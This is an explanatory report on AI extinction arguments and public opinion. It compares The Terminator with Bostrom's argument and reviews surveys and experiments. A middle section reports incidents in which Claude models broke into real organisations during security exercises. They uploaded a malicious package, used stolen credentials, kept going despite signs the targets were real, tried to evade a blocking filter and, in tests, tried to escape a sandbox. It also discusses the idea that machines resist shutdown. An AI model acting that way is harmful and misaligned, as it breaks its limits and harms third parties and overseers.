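The table compares the plot of *The Terminator*, part by part, with the argument that Bostrom and others have published, to help readers judge how much the likeness matters.

| Premise | *The Terminator* | The published argument |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable system exists | Yes, a defence computer | Yes, more capable than people at nearly everything |
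| People lose control of it | Yes | Yes |
| It is hostile to people | Yes, it treats humanity as an enemy | No, it pursues a goal that leaves people out |
| It is conscious | Yes, it becomes self-aware | Not required |
| It has robot bodies | Yes | Not required |
| It improves its own design | Not part of the plot | Yes, in Bostrom's version |
| People can fight back | Yes, and they nearly win | Perhaps not |

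The most important difference between Skynet and the machine in the warning is hostility. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* is critical of the argument but fairly reports its claim that, to the machine, people simply "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". An engineer who wanted to prevent a Skynet would try to keep the machine from becoming angry. If the danger is indifference, the engineer has to make sure that the machine's goal covers everything people care about, which is much harder. The two dangers still overlap somewhat, because Skynet attacks people when it decides that they are a threat to it, and a machine with an innocent goal might also try to stop people from switching it off.

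The consciousness and robot bodies that machines have in fiction are easier to deal with. Yampolskiy observed that the risk does not depend on whether a machine has inner experience, and it does not depend on a robot body either. A critic who proves that computers will never feel anything, or that walking robots are hard to build, has shown that the film is unrealistic but has not refuted the warning.

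An objection to either of the first two premises would damage both the film and the argument, and the better critics make objections of this kind. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Bostrom likes to compare people with gorillas, which are near extinction because a cleverer primate dominates the planet. Cegłowski replied that cleverness does not guarantee control. Stephen Hawking, however brilliant, could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and the Australian army failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. The objection is serious despite its funny examples, though neither cats nor emus generally fared well against people with more time and a stronger motive.

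The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued against the idea that a machine would resist its makers. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun said that engineers would have to be extremely talented, yet careless enough to leave out every obvious safeguard, to build a robot that destroys everything in its path when told to fetch coffee. Yampolskiy answered that a drive for self-preservation can arise without being designed, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine stays switched on. They disagree about how machines behave, and neither argument relies on fiction.

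Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that every doomsday scenario is a long chain of ifs and fails if any link does. Bostrom's argument, in Cegłowski's summary, has six premises. If each were independent and 80 per cent likely, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that all six were true. But the premises are not independent, and hardly anyone disputes the first, that thinking minds exist. There may also be several routes to the same disaster. If there were seven independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be slightly more than half. Shermer's objection therefore counts heavily against the particular story in *The Terminator* but much less against the general claim that people might lose control.

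### What could count as evidence

Some sceptics have said what would change their minds. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, begins with the "well-known Hollywood plotline" and then argues from biology and economics that extinction is possible but very unlikely. It argues that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive because machines depend on them for electricity, chips and raw materials. The paper says the danger would become more credible if the whole chain from mining to chip-making ran without human labour, or if governments built autonomous weapons of mass destruction. It calls these developments checkpoints, because people would see them coming and could intervene.

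Checking whether mines still employ miners is more useful than arguing about Skynet, because anyone can do it. But these checkpoints come late. A machine that could manipulate people would not need to replace them, and Richards and colleagues proposed to address that danger mainly by combating existing manipulation. Earlier evidence has to come from the behaviour of existing systems. If the published argument is broadly right, we should expect capable systems to sometimes cause harm while pursuing ordinary tasks, without any sign of hatred, and to sometimes continue despite signs that they ought to stop.

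In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that something like this had happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which versions of Anthropic's model Claude broke into real organisations' systems. All four occurred during security exercises that required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

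The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on the public repository from which most programmers install Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. This is hard to reconcile with Salvaggio's description of AI, less than a year earlier, as "hopelessly stupid".

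The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting it from various points in the record and editing what it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. A third, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but this was partly luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of reruns from the same point.

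The models behaved like Wiener's genie, which carries out an instruction to the letter, and not like the machines in *The Terminator*. Their instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which is a very small example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources.

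Sceptics explained the incidents more simply. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* blamed them chiefly on a failure of containment, like one that OpenAI had disclosed the week before. Anthropic agreed that proper isolation would have prevented them. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, but it changed its assessment after the reruns suggested that the models' behaviour was also at fault. The configuration error can't explain what happened in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

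Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of more break-ins than OpenAI. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in seeming both powerful and candid, which is a reason to want outside investigators. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records and its staff.

The incidents are evidence for one premise of the extinction argument, that a capable system can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary task and continue despite signs that it should stop. They provide little evidence for the remaining steps. The models were not superintelligent, and they were carrying out attacks that people had set as exercises, with the usual safeguards removed. Extinction would require a system that could overcome organised resistance from everyone, and nothing in these cases comes close to that. When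 Anthropic reran part of the Mythos 5 attack with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried to get round it, but only with simple variations, and Anthropic judged that the filter would largely have succeeded.

The behaviour also does not necessarily get worse as models improve. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent. In another set of tests, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment 59 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct, and because its pre-release tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

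## Does science fiction change what people think about AI?

Science fiction gives people examples for talking about AI, but researchers have found little evidence that it changes whether the average person supports or opposes the technology. Frightening films and pictures made people more hostile in a few cases, mostly when another influence also encouraged hostility or when the people were already devoted fans. No study found for this report directly tested whether people dismiss warnings because they resemble fiction.

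### How many people learn about AI from films

Most people have probably seen at least one of the films. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In July 2019 they asked 10,005 people in eight countries where they had learned about AI. Forty per cent named films or television shows, almost as many as named social media (45 per cent) or television reports (42 per cent). Only 13 per cent named their own use of AI products. Eden was therefore right that films are a common source of people's ideas about AI, though they are one source among several.

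Most people don't mention science fiction when asked about AI, though they may still have learned about it from films. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent, named the Terminator or Skynet. Another 554 said "robots", which they could have associated with AI because of films, factories or vacuum cleaners. In Britain, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 answers, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

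People mention films much more often when they have to imagine a disaster than when they imagine a good future. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, for half an hour to an hour each. They asked for the worst and best futures the students could imagine, however unlikely, and 50 of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. One student's answer about a distant bad future was "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were vaguer, seldom came from films, and tended to involve smart homes and robots that did the washing-up.

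Seven of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them still mentioned it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People pick up the plots from jokes and conversation, so it is hard to find anyone who hasn't been exposed to them. But fiction may matter less than it did. Vicsek and Pinter held half of their interviews before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025, and the later students relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI. Most of the surveys and experiments on the subject date from 2020 or earlier.

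### What regular viewers think

The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, but people choose what they watch. Someone who loves gadgets may both watch *Star Trek* and welcome AI, even if the programme didn't change their views. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Kelley and colleagues found that 33 per cent of Canadians but only 9 per cent of Indians expressed worry when asked how AI made them feel. They noted that this fitted claims about threatening stories in the Western media, but Canada and India differ in many other ways, and people on Indian survey panels are unusually prone to giving answers they think will please.

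Brewer and colleagues partly addressed the problem by questioning 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020 and testing whether viewing habits in March predicted a change of opinion. They measured support with three questions, about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). They also adjusted for age, education, politics, religion and other differences.

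How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support in March nor any change afterwards. Frequent viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger, and people whose first thought was of a fictional machine were no more hostile to AI than everyone else. These results count against Thierer's claim that films have frightened the public. But the survey asked about science fiction in general, which also includes helpful machines such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. Viewers and non-viewers would also not differ if everyone had absorbed the fear at second hand.

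Watching science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who rarely followed technology news, regular viewers and non-viewers had almost the same predicted support in the autumn (2.40 and 2.33). Among those who followed the news closely, predicted support was higher for viewers (2.89) than for non-viewers (2.30). But among viewers, those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues had lower predicted support (1.77) than those who never did (2.65). Talking made little difference among non-viewers.

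Brewer and colleagues had predicted the result for news, because most coverage at the time was hopeful. In a sample of 114 American news stories, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. The researchers had not predicted the result for conversation, and suggested afterwards that killer machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. The gaps look large because they are between predictions for people at the extremes of each habit. Adding all the combinations to the analysis explained less than one per cent more of the variation in people's opinions. The study also did not assign people to read the news or talk to their friends, so some other difference between them could explain the results.

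### Pictures of Skynet

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people see, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues built one into the March 2020 survey and reported it in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). All 1,936 people read the same short definition of AI. Some then read a hopeful sentence stating that some people think AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a fearful sentence stating that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

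People were also randomly assigned to see one of three sets of pictures or none. The first set showed an Amazon Echo speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The second showed two friendly-looking household robots. The third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the murderous robot in one of the *Avengers* films. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions made sixteen groups of about 120 people each. Everyone then answered the three questions about support.

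Bingaman and colleagues first looked for main effects, which are the average differences made by the pictures or the text, ignoring the other. They compared everyone who saw Skynet and Ultron with everyone who saw the other pictures or none, whatever text they had read. There was no significant difference, so the film images had no detectable effect on their own.

The text did have a main effect. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the fearful one. Only the difference between the hopeful and fearful sentences was statistically significant, so the study didn't show that either sentence changed support compared with reading neither. The effect was also small. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the fearful one about 55 per cent of the time, compared with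 50 per cent by chance.

They also found that the sentence and the pictures interacted, so the effect of each depended on the other. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw Siri and the Echo. It was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the fearful sentence and saw Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggested that people did not know what to conclude from a picture of a Terminator until they also read a fearful sentence.

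The films can explain at most part of the gap of 0.48, which is about half a point on a five-point scale. Average support differed by 0.18 between the two sentences across all the pictures. Chance probably widened the gap too, because the gap is between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups. In groups of this size, the highest and lowest averages would typically be about 0.3 apart even if the words and pictures had no effect. The interaction between words and pictures is probably real, because it passed a statistical test covering all sixteen groups, but like the effect of the text it accounted for only about one per cent of the variation in support.

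Briefly seeing a logo and a robot is also much weaker exposure to science fiction than watching a two-hour film. Bingaman and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted or whether repetition would have strengthened it.

### The words "killer robots"

If films affect opinion about any use of AI, they should affect opinion about armed robots, the use closest to the plot of *The Terminator*. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in 2018 and described the results in Good Authority, where political scientists write about their research.

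Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons, and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked which popular films and series people had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half of the sample answered this question before the ones about weapons, so that they had just been reminded of films, which psychologists call priming. The other half answered it afterwards.

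Neither the words nor the priming had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found no significant effect from the label in an earlier survey. Nor did support for a campaign against the weapons change when the question called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots instead of describing it neutrally. She concluded that the campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had.

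People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the questions about films first. Their general opposition might have some other cause, since they had chosen to watch the films. The effect of question order is better evidence that films influence opinion, because the order was random. But it appeared only among people who had seen the most science fiction, and a result from a small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one from the whole.

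Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans have their own reasons for disliking these weapons. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening name creates the opposition. It is weaker evidence against the influence of films, because people do not always know what has influenced them, as the Budapest students showed. Reminding people of science fiction is also unlikely to change their views much if nearly everyone has seen a killer robot on screen and most people already oppose the weapons.

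*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that fiction's influence on lay people is complex and depends strongly on context.

### Watching a whole film

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, used a complete film instead of a picture or a phrase. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science-fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. Afterwards the students answered questions about humanlike robots that help elderly people.

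Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do. They scored one point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost the same about two weeks later. This is the kind of evidence needed for the first link in Eden's chain. But the students were not significantly more willing to use such a robot or to get one for a relative.

Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots also felt that the robots fitted better with their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. The experiment randomised only which film the students saw, so the relationships among their responses are correlations. Appel and colleagues suggested that a clearer idea might also put some people off, which would cancel out the gain in willingness.

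The experiment was too small to rule out an effect on willingness. The results were compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. *Robot and Frank* is also a gentle film, so the results don't show how a film like *The Terminator* affects viewers. Appel and colleagues accepted that a story about dangerous machines might have had a different effect.

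Other experiments Appel and colleagues describe suggest that fiction can be reassuring and that audiences do not treat it quite like fact. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it. In another, people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from one with an everyday setting. This qualifies the claim, from research Drezner cited, that people process fiction and non-fiction in much the same way.

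Fiction can also change opinions that a question about support for AI would not measure. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018, Perspectives on Politics), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Many commentators had assumed that such stories would reduce people's trust in politics and their belief that they could influence it, but they did not. *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* (Dolan, 2025) describes three studies by researchers in China, in which science fiction made people identify more with humanity as a whole, apparently because it inspired awe. Neither result is about AI, but they make it hard to argue that stories never affect attitudes, or that gloomy stories simply make people give up.

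### Familiar stories about AI

Cave and colleagues instead asked people about the stories themselves, in a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. Respondents who had heard of AI saw eight statements about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. They marked the ones they had come across in the media or in conversation, then rated each from 1 to 10 on two scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 count as likely.

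| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and social life | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Make people prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
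| Let people live forever through better medicine | 19% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Cave and colleagues called the statement about more powerful computers "Uprising". Of the eight statements, it most resembles a film plot, and almost twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely. If people rejected ideas because they had seen them in films, we would expect more of them to think it unlikely. But the wording was mild, so people could agree that computers would become more powerful without expecting them to attack anyone, and some respondents may have been thinking only of faster calculation.

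The four statements that most people had heard were also the four that most people thought likely. The availability heuristic would produce this pattern, but the media may also repeat likely predictions more often than unlikely ones, and eight statements are too few to tell which explanation is right. Familiarity was almost unrelated to concern. People had heard a great deal about both an easier life and mass redundancy, but feared only mass redundancy.

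### Has anyone measured dismissal?

These researchers measured support, opposition, concern, willingness to use a robot, or how likely a prediction seemed. None compared reactions to the same warning with and without a reminder of a film. Measuring support for AI is a poor substitute for that comparison, because someone can dislike AI for its effect on jobs and still think talk of extinction is silly.

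Bingaman and colleagues came closest to testing whether science fiction makes people dismiss warnings about AI, although that was not their question. Some participants read a warning about the end of humanity with a picture of Skynet beside it. If the film made the warning look ridiculous, these people should have been less worried by it and more supportive of AI. Instead, their support was the lowest of all sixteen groups. Similarly, if the name "killer robots" made the danger sound childish, it should have reduced opposition to the weapons, but it did not. Still, a picture of a Terminator could make people like AI less without making the warning more believable.

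Brewer and colleagues suggested that science-fiction fans who followed the news were so favourable to AI because hopeful coverage had made films about menacing AI seem implausible or exaggerated. If so, the coverage may have led fans to dismiss the films, and perhaps similar warnings too. But the survey didn't ask whether fans found the films plausible.

Vicsek and Pinter suggested that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots, and their Budapest interviews are the best evidence that this happens. A few of the 60 students they interviewed had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more optimistic about AI. But only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated something true. One said that the films all have "a little bit of truth in them" but amplify it terribly.

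Students more often put the danger far in the future than disbelieved in it outright. Many thought something like the films might happen, but typically in 100 or 200 years, which leaves little reason to act now. Vicsek and Pinter did not show that the films made the danger seem so distant, because they had no comparison group who pictured it differently. The students may just have thought the technology would take a long time. Some of those interviewed after ChatGPT appeared said recent progress had made the films more believable, while others said using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were. An experiment on dismissal would therefore have to ask people when they expect the danger as well as whether they believe in it. Otherwise it would count someone who expects a catastrophe in 200 years as having taken the warning seriously.

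## Does the public dismiss warnings about advanced AI as science fiction?

Most Americans now say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and very few people who reject the warnings mention science fiction. But most people seldom think about the danger, and hardly any treat it as a leading political issue. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

### Why some people disagreed in 2023

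In early June 2023, the American research organisation Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 adults a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and company heads had just signed the statement. After adjusting the sample to match the adult population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of them still agreed.

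The researchers then asked 1,101 new people whether they agreed with the statement and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
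| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Of the 1,101 people in this sample, 31.2 per cent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 2.9 per cent objected that the fear was science fiction, which is roughly ten people, or about 0.9 per cent of the sample. One of them wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". Some of the ten blamed films for other people's fear, much as Thierer does.

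The most common objection, that other problems matter more, is partly due to the wording of the statement. Many people wrote that AI was not as bad as nuclear war, but someone can think that and still want the government to act on AI. Younger respondents raised other priorities much more often than older ones (43 per cent against 28), and many of these answers were about climate change. Rethink Priorities did not weight this second sample to match the population, so the percentages are only a rough guide to national opinion.

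### Why the count may be too low

People don't always know why they disbelieve something, and Rethink Priorities warned that respondents' explanations might be rationalisations. A respondent might find extinction by AI absurd because it sounds like a film, but write that climate change is more urgent. The written answers were also brief, so someone with several reasons may have given only one.

The coding rule also lowered the count. The researchers coded only what people wrote explicitly, so someone who called extinction "really far-fetched" did not count as objecting to science fiction unless they also mentioned fiction. One respondent remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that 39 years had gone by. *The Terminator* also came out in 1984, but the answer doesn't show whether the film had anything to do with the paper. A few people thought AI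 was harmless because it has no emotions or no body, so they may have been thinking of the machines in films without saying so.

Still, even if the warnings' likeness to science fiction were the real reason for every disagreement in the survey, it would account for only 31 per cent of the sample. A narrower estimate counts those who mentioned science fiction and everyone who said that AI would not cause extinction, was not a threat yet, would stay under control, was incapable of harm or had no body. Ignoring overlaps, that gives 62.3 per cent of those who disagreed, or about 19 per cent of the whole sample. Even this estimate attributes much too much to fiction. One person, for example, thought the danger was far off because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, which is a judgement about the technology.

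Rethink Priorities did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement. Some of them may have found the warning easier to believe because they had seen the film, so the survey can't show whether fiction reduced support for the statement overall.

### How concern has changed

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 adults polled were very or somewhat concerned. That November, the share was 43 per cent in a poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36 per cent, although it was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to the marketing website MarketingProfs. YouGov reported that concern grew again after March 2025. The famous science fiction films were already decades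 old, so they can hardly explain either the fall or the rise.

Concern has also split along political lines, which the national figures do not show. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned, at 42 and 45 per cent. By 2026 the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups have presumably seen much the same films, so the new 17-point gap probably has more to do with party politics, or with whom each side trusts, than with science fiction.

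Polls in September 2026, after a series of warnings from people in the AI industry, found widespread concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

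AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. But similar shares of both parties, and about eight in ten adults overall, said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described the danger of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". The poll is weaker evidence of public views on extinction than Quinnipiac's, because a person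 may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or data centres, and it is easy to agree that people should stay in control.

All these percentages depend heavily on the question. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered a choice of verbal answers and estimated that 66 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". This result fits Eden's complaint best. Two months later, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage instead, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15 per cent. Some very high answers raised the average to 26 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of people said zero. Opinion can't have changed that much in two months. YouGov's question has a different weakness, because someone who is "concerned about the possibility" may think that extinction is likely, or only that it would be terrible.

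People also accept statements that are hard to reconcile. Android Central, a technology website, reported an October 2025 YouGov poll under the headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline was accurate, at least one in ten respondents held both views.

How many people agree with a warning about AI depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares several groups' responses to the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement, while in 2024 about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. Among people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the danger of superintelligence, 93 per cent agreed before it began.

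### Belief without salience

People can agree with a warning about AI without worrying much about it. In June 2023, when 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68 per cent worried at most a little in their daily lives about the harm AI might do. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

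In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people treated it as a major issue. Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of voters in late May and early June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and left AI off the list, which leaves about 2 per cent who expected it and listed AI. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with one in seventeen of all voters, though rounding makes the comparison rough.

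These voters may still care, contrary to Jain's title. They may expect the disaster in a distant century, as many of the Budapest students did. They may see nobody to vote for, since 39 per cent of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well. Or they may not believe their answer to the pollster firmly enough to act on it. New Humanist, a British magazine, suggested that there is no mass protest because superintelligence also promises great benefits, and it is hard to rally people against a machine that might cure a relative's cancer. In Britain, too, the share of people who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction grew from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023, without much visible effect.

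AI ranks low among public concerns outside the United States as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement was in the news, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

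Neither Eden nor Thierer described a public in which many people say that AI might end humanity and then vote on something else.

### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, tested which warnings would prompt people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

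Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst. That theme ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only relative appeal, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. When pollsters ask about each danger separately, levels of concern are almost the same. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. People seem to worry about all of these dangers but pick the nearer one when they have to choose.

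Each theme also had only three messages. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist, lowered the average for mental health, and different wording might have changed the score for existential risk. Finding a message compelling also doesn't always lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues argued that talk of extinction fails to move people because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything similar. They also suggested that blockbusters make an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains" instead of serious debate. Eden makes the same argument, but the test can't check it because none of the comparisons varied how much a message resembled a film. Avoiding reminders of death can't be the whole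 explanation, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives campaigners similar advice for a different reason. FrameWorks, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, wants the public to pay attention to discrimination by AI systems, and it treats the idea that AI is an existential threat as a misconception. Some people in its interviews and focus groups believed AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over", but they seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness. Examples of biased software in policing, health insurance and child welfare also turned the focus groups' conversation away from extinction.

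These participants did not dismiss the danger as science fiction. If anything, they feared the kind of machine science fiction depicts. Someone who understood the argument about badly specified goals would have no reason to relax on hearing that the machine isn't conscious. The FrameWorks interviews therefore offer weak support for Eden's belief that people have the wrong picture of the danger, and for Thierer's belief that the picture frightens them. The researchers held about 100 interviews and six focus groups of six people each, and did not report how many participants changed their minds. According to the FrameWorks Institute's account of its methods, the fieldwork ended in August 2024, well before the 2026 polls. Its three survey experiments included 7,867 people in all, but they tested messages about bias and did not measure fear of extinction.

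A slogan may also be a poor test of how people respond to a warning that needs explaining. At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, who runs a research institute concerned with the danger of superintelligence, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a physicist, and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. At this event, newcomers who heard the argument explained did not find it laughable. But they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and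 Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Some critics of the warnings worry instead that the public takes them too seriously and neglects the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

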